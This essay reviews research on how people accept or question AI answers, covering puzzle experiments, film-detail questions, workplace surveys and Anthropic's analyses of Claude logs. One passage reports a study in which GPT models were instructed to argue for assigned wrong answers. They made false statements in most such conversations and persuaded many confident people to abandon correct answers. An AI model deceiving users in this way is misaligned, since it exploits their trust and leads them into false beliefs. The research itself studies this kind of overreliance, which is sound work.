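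The time limit made the puzzles harder, as measured by unaided accuracy, which fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. Yet people didn't use the chatbot more often (they used it on 49.9% of puzzles with the limit and 53.9% without), and they didn't follow its wrong answers more often either. This comparison is the closest these experiments come to testing the effect of difficulty, and it doesn't support the idea that people rely on AI more when a task gets harder. It isn't a fair test, though, because typing a question uses up some of the 30 seconds, so the limit also made it harder to get help.

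Shaw and Nave report that time pressure increased surrender in their pooled data, but they compare people who followed a wrong answer with people who rejected it and then solved the puzzle. Under time pressure, most people who rejected a wrong answer failed to find the right one, so surrender can appear to increase even if nobody becomes more willing to follow wrong answers. Their pooled analysis also implies that people under time pressure followed 80% of the wrong answers, while the table gives 72%, perhaps because the analysis treats puzzles that people didn't finish in time differently.

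The bonus and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they became better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Because Shaw and Nave introduced the bonus and feedback together, it is unclear whether people tried harder or learned that this chatbot made mistakes.

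Wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered this group's score, to 45.5% of the puzzles, 19 points below what they solved unaided. The group without a bonus or feedback lost only 12 points (30.7% compared with 42.4%), because people who are worse at a task have fewer right answers to lose.

### Trust, effortful thought and reasoning ability

After the puzzles, participants rated their trust in AI and how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and took a two-minute reasoning test. In the pooled data, the odds of following a wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle rose 4.4-fold with each standard deviation increase in trust. Enjoyment of effortful thinking roughly halved those odds, and a higher reasoning score cut them by almost two-thirds.

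The result for trust may be inflated because people rated their trust after the puzzles, a problem that also affected the study of prescribing doctors. The result for reasoning ability is more directly relevant to difficulty, because the same puzzle is harder for someone who scores lower on the test. It suggests that people follow wrong answers more when they would struggle alone. But people who struggle are also more likely to reach the tempting wrong answer on their own. In the second experiment, reasoning scores did not predict how often people used the chatbot or how often they followed it.

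### Did people save the chatbot for hard puzzles?

Shaw and Nave name task complexity as a likely cause of surrender, but they didn't vary it. Their article reports no results for individual puzzles, and their statistical models only adjust for differences between puzzles. With the data for each attempt, another researcher could rank the seven puzzles by how well people did alone and see whether people consulted the chatbot more on the hardest. But seven puzzles are hardly better than the five objects in the brainstorming experiment, since a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant even in a one-sided test.

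The published averages allow a rough test of whether people saved the chatbot for puzzles they couldn't solve themselves. If they did, they should have done well on the puzzles they attempted without it. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was right, people consulted and followed it on 54.4% × 92.7% = 50.4% of the puzzles. They solved 71.0% in total, so they solved the other 20.6% without consulting it. They attempted 45.6% of the puzzles that way, which gives a success rate of 45%, practically the same as the 45.8% success rate of people who had no chatbot.

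There is no sign that people chose the chatbot for the puzzles that were hard for them. These puzzles may be a special case, because the tempting answer makes a hard puzzle feel easy. Habit seems to have mattered more than difficulty. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never, and people who reported more trust in AI used it more.

### Delegating a task or surrendering it

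Shaw and Nave distinguish surrender from "cognitive offloading", which means strategically delegating a particular task to a tool, such as a calculator, while continuing to reason. A person who surrenders accepts the AI's answer as their own without evaluating it.

Their way of counting doesn't match these definitions. Someone who consults the chatbot counts as surrendering if they follow a wrong answer, and as offloading if they reject it and solve the puzzle. A person who takes ChatGPT's answer because they reason that it is better than they are at arithmetic puzzles has delegated strategically, but counts as having surrendered. Someone who checks the answer carefully but misses the error also counts as having surrendered. The count leaves out anyone who accepts a *right* answer without thinking. The 73.2% is therefore the share of wrong answers that people followed, not a measure of how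 often they stopped thinking.

Participants opened the chatbot deliberately, and the experiments don't show that they accepted its answers any less deliberately. The best evidence of uncritical acceptance is that the errors were easy to catch. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Shaw says that people could verify the answers "pretty easily", so most of those who followed a wrong answer probably didn't check it. But people can decide not to check a source they consider reliable, especially when a mistake has no consequences.

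People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77.0 out of 100 compared with 65.3 for people without it. In the third experiment, where people rated each answer separately, they were no more confident when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong, which shows that they usually didn't notice its errors. They may still have known they were relying on it, since anyone who thinks ChatGPT is nearly always right should feel confident after copying its answer. They overtrusted this chatbot, but they had no reason to suspect that researchers had tampered with it.

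Shaw told Dolan that the researchers believe users "often slip into cognitive surrender without realizing". That may be true, but their main results come from final answers and confidence ratings, which can't show whether users realized what they were doing. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), an article about software development, adopts the term but says surrender can also be intentional. If so, surrender differs from delegation in the lack of checking rather than the lack of awareness.

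Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Nave said in the conference call that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". But people have to decide whether to surrender before they know whether the AI is right. A current chatbot would almost certainly solve the bat-and-ball puzzle nearly every time. Under Fok and Weld's strategy grading, it is therefore appropriate for someone who gets fewer than half of such puzzles right to accept its answers unchecked.

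Some published criticism concerns the theory behind the experiments. Shaw and Nave add AI as a "System 3" to the popular division of thinking into a fast, intuitive "System 1" and a slow, deliberate "System 2". Melnikoff and Bargh (2023), in *Hoist by its own petard*, had already argued that the first two systems do not exist. If they are right, there is little basis for adding a third, but the findings about who followed which answers don't depend on this theory.

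*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) raises two objections that matter more here. The first is that following AI advice is usually rational, so a fall in independent judgement may just be an efficient division of labour. The second is that Shaw and Nave measured only right and wrong answers, although people who are unsure can also decline to answer.

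### Questions that people knew they couldn't answer

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people to address these objections. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and let people decline to answer. They chose details that their chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

Without the chatbot, 36% of responses in the first experiment were some form of "I don't know". With it, only 6% were. The second experiment, which used wrong answers recorded in advance, produced a fall from 44% to 3%. In the third, people also rated their confidence:

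| No money at stake | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence (0 to 100) | 29.6 | 75.9 |

People without the chatbot had a realistic idea of how little they knew, because their average confidence was close to their accuracy. For people with the chatbot, confidence was more than seven times accuracy. They answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so they must have given up some answers they would otherwise have got right.

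In the fourth experiment, some people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder on every question, so answering was worthwhile only for someone more than 50% sure. Without the chatbot, people declined 41% of the questions, got 27% right and got 32% wrong, losing half a cent per question. With the chatbot, they declined 8%, got 16% right and got 76% wrong, losing 6 cents per question. The money did make them more careful. They consulted the chatbot on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and declined 8% of questions instead of 2%. In the last experiment, the chatbot's answer appeared automatically, and people again almost stopped saying "I don't know".

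Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the chatbot's advice can't have been sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants couldn't have foreseen that. They received no feedback during the task, and a chatbot is an obvious place to look up a detail from a film. When the researchers tried the same questions on three leading models, all three failed on the hardest but were often right on the others. The experiments still show how far people's confidence can exceed their accuracy when they can't check an answer, which is overtrust even if it starts from a reasonable assumption.

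People in the third experiment consulted the chatbot on 91% of the film questions when no money was at stake, compared with about 54% of Shaw and Nave's puzzles. The difference would fit the idea that people turn to AI when they can tell a task is beyond them, but it could also arise because asking about a film took one click, while asking about a puzzle meant typing a question. The researchers meant all six film questions to be hard and don't report results for each one, so their experiments can't show whether people relied on the chatbot more as the questions got harder.

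### Wrong answers that come with an argument

People's confidence in their first answer is a closer stand-in for difficulty. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rate how sure they were of each answer. Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor". In one group the advisor was a person. In the others it was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was correct.

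In the first two experiments, the last discussion was about a question the person had been very unsure of (21–23% confident on average). The AI always argued for the other answer, and 84% of people switched to it. In the third experiment, the last discussion was about the question the person had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and 42% still switched to the wrong answer.

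People who are unsure of their answer may switch without any persuasion. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this at about 40% for the unsure group and 3% for the confident group. With these switches excluded, the AI persuaded roughly 73% of the unsure people who would otherwise have kept their answer, and 40% of the confident ones. The two groups come from different experiments, but less confident people also switched more often within each experiment.

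Confidence also affected whether people could resist a wrong answer in particular. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the AI's earlier record couldn't explain the result, and estimated how often people would switch:

| Confidence in first answer | From a right answer to a wrong one | From a wrong answer to a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 83% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% |

When people were only moderately confident, the AI could persuade them of a wrong answer about as easily as a right one. Something similar happened in the crowd-counting experiments when the pictures were hard.

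Shaw and Nave attribute surrender partly to chatbots' fluent, confident writing, but they couldn't test this because their chatbot always gave a short explanation. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some people saw only one line stating the AI's answer instead of having a conversation. Of these people, 17% gave up a right answer they had been confident in, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

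Fluency can't explain the whole difference, because a conversation also takes longer and lets people raise objections. The single line was labelled "The LLM Assistant says:", while the people in conversations had read only that they would talk to an adviser. Someone wary of AI might therefore have discounted the line more, although 94% of the people who talked to the AI in a later experiment realised what it was. Unlike an ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake, this AI also had instructions to defend its answer, and it made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which it argued for a wrong one.

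Feedback helped people resist, as it may have done in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. The AI argued for the wrong answer in four conversations, and some people learned this after each one. In the fifth conversation, 21% of them let it talk them out of a right answer they were confident in, compared with 48% of people who got no feedback. The people without feedback were no more resistant after four false arguments than people who had heard four true ones.

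An AI's manner can also affect how readily people follow it. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* by Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), 462 working adults made six judgements comparing populations, and an AI recommended the option they hadn't chosen. For half of the participants, it first acknowledged their point of view and called their choice understandable. This raised the odds of switching from a right answer to a wrong one by about 50%, and from a wrong answer to a right one by about 80%. The difference between the two increases wasn't statistically significant, so there was no clear sign that the considerate wording helped people judge when to follow the AI.

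## Evidence from workplaces, surveys and chatbot logs

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers picked the task and decided when to offer an AI's suggestion. At work, people choose which tasks to give an AI, which tool to use and when to stop and check. Researchers have studied these choices by surveying workers, by giving a chatbot to some employees but not others, and by analysing records of real chatbot conversations.

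### When workers say they think critically

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The researchers, from Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, recruited them through the website Prolific, and nearly all used ChatGPT. Each person described three real tasks, which gave 936 usable examples. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically and rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that they could do it without AI, that the AI could do it, and that they could evaluate the AI's output.

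Workers said they had thought critically on 59% of the tasks. The three kinds of confidence went with this in different directions:

| One more point of confidence in | Change in the odds of reporting critical thinking |
|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | −50% |
| One's own ability to do it without AI | +30% |
| One's ability to evaluate the AI's output | +36% |

For a worker with a 60% chance of thinking critically about a task, one more point of confidence in the AI would lower that chance to about 43%, while one more point of confidence in their own ability would raise it to about 66%. General trust in AI made no difference in this model, perhaps because the ratings for each task already captured it. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, conclude from these results that the effect of confidence on critical thinking depends on what people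 are confident in.

Lee and colleagues did not measure task difficulty directly. Their closest measure was the question about doing the task without AI. If people doubt themselves most on tasks that are hard for them, the result suggests that they examine AI output less on hard tasks. This fits the finding from the crowd-counting experiments that people follow advice more when they are less sure of themselves. But Lee and colleagues note that their analysis can't establish causes. Someone who knows a subject well will also spot more of the AI's errors, which may be what makes them think critically.

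Lee and colleagues also write that AI tools encourage overreliance, but their survey can't show this because nobody checked whether the AI's output was right. A worker who doesn't check ChatGPT's output on a task it does well is delegating sensibly.

### Trivial tasks, high stakes and unfamiliar subjects

Workers also explained in their own words why they had or hadn't thought critically. Of the 319 workers, 83 said they hadn't because they trusted or relied on the AI, 55 because a task was too trivial, such as writing a social media post or summarizing a meeting, and 44 because they had no time. One salesperson had to meet a daily quota or risk losing their job, and so didn't "have much room to ponder over the result". But 116 people said they thought critically to avoid bad consequences. A pharmacist double-checked a training record that ChatGPT had helped her write, because an error could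 have led to her suspension.

The cost-benefit account of reliance predicts this, since checking is worth more when a mistake has serious consequences. But the numbers only count how many people mentioned each reason, not how often it decided what they did. The broad type of task (creating something, finding information or getting advice) made no significant difference to whether people reported critical thinking.

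High stakes give people a reason to check an AI's output, but that doesn't help much if they can't judge it. Fifty-eight people described obstacles to inspecting the output, such as knowing too little about the subject, and 72 had trouble improving it. Some doubted their own ability to write a legal letter, so they accepted the AI's version by default. Because legal letters are hard to write as well as risky to get wrong, the people with the most reason to check them may also be the least able to do so.

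Lee and colleagues also worry about trivial tasks, arguing that people who think critically only when the stakes are high will get too little practice to do it well. Lisanne Bainbridge similarly argued in 1983 that industrial automation takes over routine work and leaves people unprepared for the exceptions. The argument is plausible, but a survey taken at a single point in time can't test it.

### A week with ChatGPT at a consulting firm

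In *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) report a field experiment at a technology consulting firm in China. In August 2023, they randomly assigned 250 employees to work with or without a ChatGPT account for about a week. Those with accounts chose what to use ChatGPT for, and used it 34 times on average.

Supervisors, who didn't know about the experiment, then rated each employee's creativity that week. The average was 4.14 out of 5 for employees with ChatGPT and 3.05 for those without. All the employees also wrote suggestions for protecting staff privacy, which two outside raters scored. Employees with ChatGPT scored higher here too, but by a smaller margin, with 3.11 versus 2.78 for novelty and 3.15 versus 2.87 for usefulness.

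Sun and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT mainly helps people who use "metacognitive strategies", meaning that they plan their work, track whether their approach is working and change it if it isn't. Their main evidence is about "cognitive job resources", such as useful information and chances to switch between simple and complex tasks, which they treat as an intermediate step between using ChatGPT and being more creative. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT raised these resources by 1.01 points for employees who used the strategies a lot and by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points for those who used them little. Employees with more of these resources got higher creativity ratings.

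It is less clear that the gains in creativity themselves depended on the strategies. The published models split the effect into a part that runs through job resources and a part that doesn't. Adding the two gives these estimates of how much ChatGPT raised each rating:

| Rating | Employees who planned and monitored little | Employees who planned and monitored a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity, rated by supervisors | +0.86 | +0.83 |
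| Novelty, rated by outsiders | −0.10 | +0.56 |
| Usefulness, rated by outsiders | −0.12 | +0.43 |

("Little" and "a lot" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.)

In the supervisors' ratings, employees who planned a lot and those who planned a little gained about the same from ChatGPT. In the outsiders' ratings, those who planned a lot gained more, which fits the researchers' conclusion better. But this is because they scored lower than the others without ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, the two groups' predicted scores were practically the same. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT raised creativity ratings, but weak evidence that planning and monitoring made the difference.

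Employees reported their strategies after the week was over, so having ChatGPT may have changed their answers. If some of them used ChatGPT to write their privacy suggestions, the outside raters were partly scoring ChatGPT's writing.

Sun and colleagues did not record whether employees adopted the AI's suggestions or how hard their tasks were. Someone who monitors their own thinking might adopt more of ChatGPT's suggestions because they ask better questions, or fewer because they reject the weaker ones. They could become more creative in either case.

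### How often chatbot users question the answer

AI developers hold records of conversations, so they can observe people's choices without asking about them. *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. Anthropic used a version of Claude to check each one for certain signs of skilled use. In about 12% of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, an app or a piece of code.

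| What the user did | All conversations | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined the work over several messages | 85.7% | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Clarified their goal | 51.1% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Noticed that Claude might lack context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checked facts | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

When Claude made something for them, users gave more instructions but questioned the result less. The differences are too big to be chance in samples this large. People may not examine polished work because it looks finished. Anthropic also suggests that factual accuracy may matter less in tasks such as designing a web page, or that people may test the result elsewhere, for example by running the code.

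People may have checked more answers than they openly questioned, since someone can compare an answer with what they already know and never mention it. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, which excludes people who took the first answer and left, so the rates of questioning across all chats are probably even lower. Users who refined their work questioned Claude's reasoning more often than those who didn't (17.9% against 3.2%), but a longer conversation also gives people more chances to do both.

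Artifacts are a poor proxy for task difficulty, because a party invitation and a complicated program both count. Anthropic did not compare simple and complex tasks in this study.

### Handing decisions over to a chatbot

Some people ask a chatbot to decide for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for the risk that users would form false beliefs or hand over moral judgements or personal decisions. One version of Claude filtered out conversations where these risks hardly arise, such as purely technical ones, and another rated each risk in the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, so the rates for each level are approximate.

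According to Anthropic's summary of the study, users systematically handed over moral judgements in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and decisions across many areas of life in about 1 in 6,000. More often, in about 1 in 113 conversations, users regularly delegated significant decisions, but not in most areas of their lives. Many asked for the exact words to send to a partner or relative and seemed to use them unchanged.

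These people knew they were relying on an AI, because they had asked it what to do. Sharma and colleagues found that they rarely pushed back. Some later regretted relying on it and complained that a message Claude had drafted didn't sound like them. People can knowingly adopt an AI's wording without foreseeing the result.

Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average, but their ratings fell below average when they appeared to have acted against their own values as a result. Users who had adopted false beliefs, however, still rated the conversations favourably. People who judge their reliance by how satisfied they feel at the time may therefore miss the cases that matter most.

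About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk rating, the highest share of any topic, compared with less than 1% in software development. The researchers counted help with technical tasks as no risk, even if a programmer pasted in 500 lines of code without reading them, so the lower rate doesn't show that people rely less on AI for technical work.

### What users do when tasks get more complex

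Another series of Anthropic studies, the Economic Index, does measure complexity. Anthropic has Claude answer the same questions about every conversation in a sample. Complexity means how long a person would need to do the task without AI, as The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* explains. In two million transcripts from November 2025, Claude saved people more time on complex tasks but failed at them more often.

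A long task isn't always one that people would get wrong. Claude also judged its own success from the transcripts, so a task with an error that neither Claude nor the user noticed could have counted as a success. Still, if an AI fails more often on complex tasks, people have more reason to check its work on them.

Anthropic's study of Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs computer code with limited supervision, offers some evidence that people do not simply stop supervising AI on hard tasks. MarketNews reproduces figures from the study, which cover 500,000 sessions. As tasks became more complex, users were more likely to interrupt Claude, and Claude stopped more often to ask questions.

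More interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision. Suppose Claude makes 10 mistakes in a batch of simple tasks and users interrupt it over 4 of them. In a batch of complex tasks, it makes 20 mistakes and users interrupt it over 6. Users interrupt more often on the complex tasks, but the share of mistakes they catch falls from 40% to 30%. To show whether people become more or less careful, Anthropic would have to measure interruptions as a share of the mistakes users could have caught.

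The same study found that experienced users supervise differently. ScoutOS's *The State of AI Agents in 2026* reports that new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead. Researchers would reach opposite conclusions about whether these users had become careless depending on whether they counted only approvals or only interruptions.

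### Harder tasks and better tools

Even a perfect record of which AI answers people accept would not show how task difficulty affects acceptance, because people choose their tools to suit their tasks. In an invented example, a worker uses two chatbots and accepts 50% of the weaker one's answers and 80% of the stronger one's, however hard the task is. She takes 80 of her 100 easy tasks to the weaker chatbot and 80 of her 100 hard tasks to the stronger one. Her record would show that she accepted 56% of answers on easy tasks and 74% on hard ones, even though difficulty did not change how readily she accepted either chatbot's answers.

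| Tasks | Accepted from the weaker chatbot | Accepted from the stronger chatbot | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 40 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 56% |
| 100 hard | 10 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 74% |

The user's records show that she accepted suggestions 18 percentage points more often on hard tasks, although difficulty had no effect on how she treated either chatbot's answers. The gap appears because she used the chatbot whose answers she accepted more often for a larger share of her hard tasks than of her easy ones. Comparing easy and hard tasks within each chatbot would correct for this, unless she also gave the stronger chatbot only the hard tasks she expected it to do well.

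Users' experience with AI can also confound the link between task difficulty and acceptance. Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report found that longer-standing users bring higher-value tasks to Claude and are more likely to get a successful answer (Anthropic, 2026). PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* notes that the difference in success persists after controlling for task type, model and country. Practice may explain the difference, but people who got poor results may also have quit within six months and so never counted as experienced. If experienced users both bring harder tasks and accept more answers, their experience could account for the entire link between difficulty and acceptance.

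Logs also leave out the tasks that people did without AI. Suppose someone asks Claude about 9 of 10 hard problems and 2 of 10 easy ones, then accepts 6 of the 9 answers on the hard problems and both answers on the easy ones. In the log, their acceptance rate is lower on hard problems (67% against 100%), even though they adopted the AI's answer on 60% of all the hard problems and only 20% of all the easy ones. Lee and colleagues' survey has the same limitation, because it asked only about tasks for which people had used AI.

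### Reliance that people don't report

Surveys miss reliance that people don't notice or have forgotten, such as using an idea without remembering that it came from a chatbot. People may also misreport how much critical thinking they did. Lee and colleagues showed participants examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email, before asking about their own, which may have led some to recall more than they had done. Participants also sometimes confused putting less effort into a task with putting less effort into thinking critically about it.

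Other workers know they used AI but hide it, perhaps because their employer forbids it or they fear looking lazy or replaceable. Several of Lee and colleagues' participants edited AI text to make it sound less like AI, and one made sure that an email from ChatGPT "did sound like an email that I had composed myself". This may be ordinary editing, but it also makes the AI's contribution harder to see.

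People may be more likely to hide their use of AI on difficult tasks, which would lead surveys to understate reliance on the hardest work. A consultant, for example, may admit to using ChatGPT for meeting notes but not for the analysis that clients pay for. Lee and colleagues did not recruit people through their employers, which should have made it easier to be honest, but they could include only people who admitted to using AI at work. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, nobody in the group without accounts reported using ChatGPT, but this could not be checked against the firm's usage logs, which covered only the accounts it had given out.

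Chat logs don't depend on anyone's honesty or memory, but they don't show what users do after the chat ends. A user may delete the answer, rewrite it, check it with a colleague or send it unread. For this reason, *The AI Fluency Index* leaves out 13 of the 24 skills in its framework, including being honest about the AI's role in a piece of work. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if a user came back to the conversation to express it, so they think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound.

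In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had lacked information about Claude's effects outside the chat, and presented first results from a survey launched in April to fill that gap. But surveys depend on people remembering what they did and reporting it honestly. A better test would combine chat logs and survey answers from the same people. With their permission, researchers could ask them how hard a task looked before they chose a tool, compare the chat with the finished work, and then ask them what they thought they had taken from the AI.
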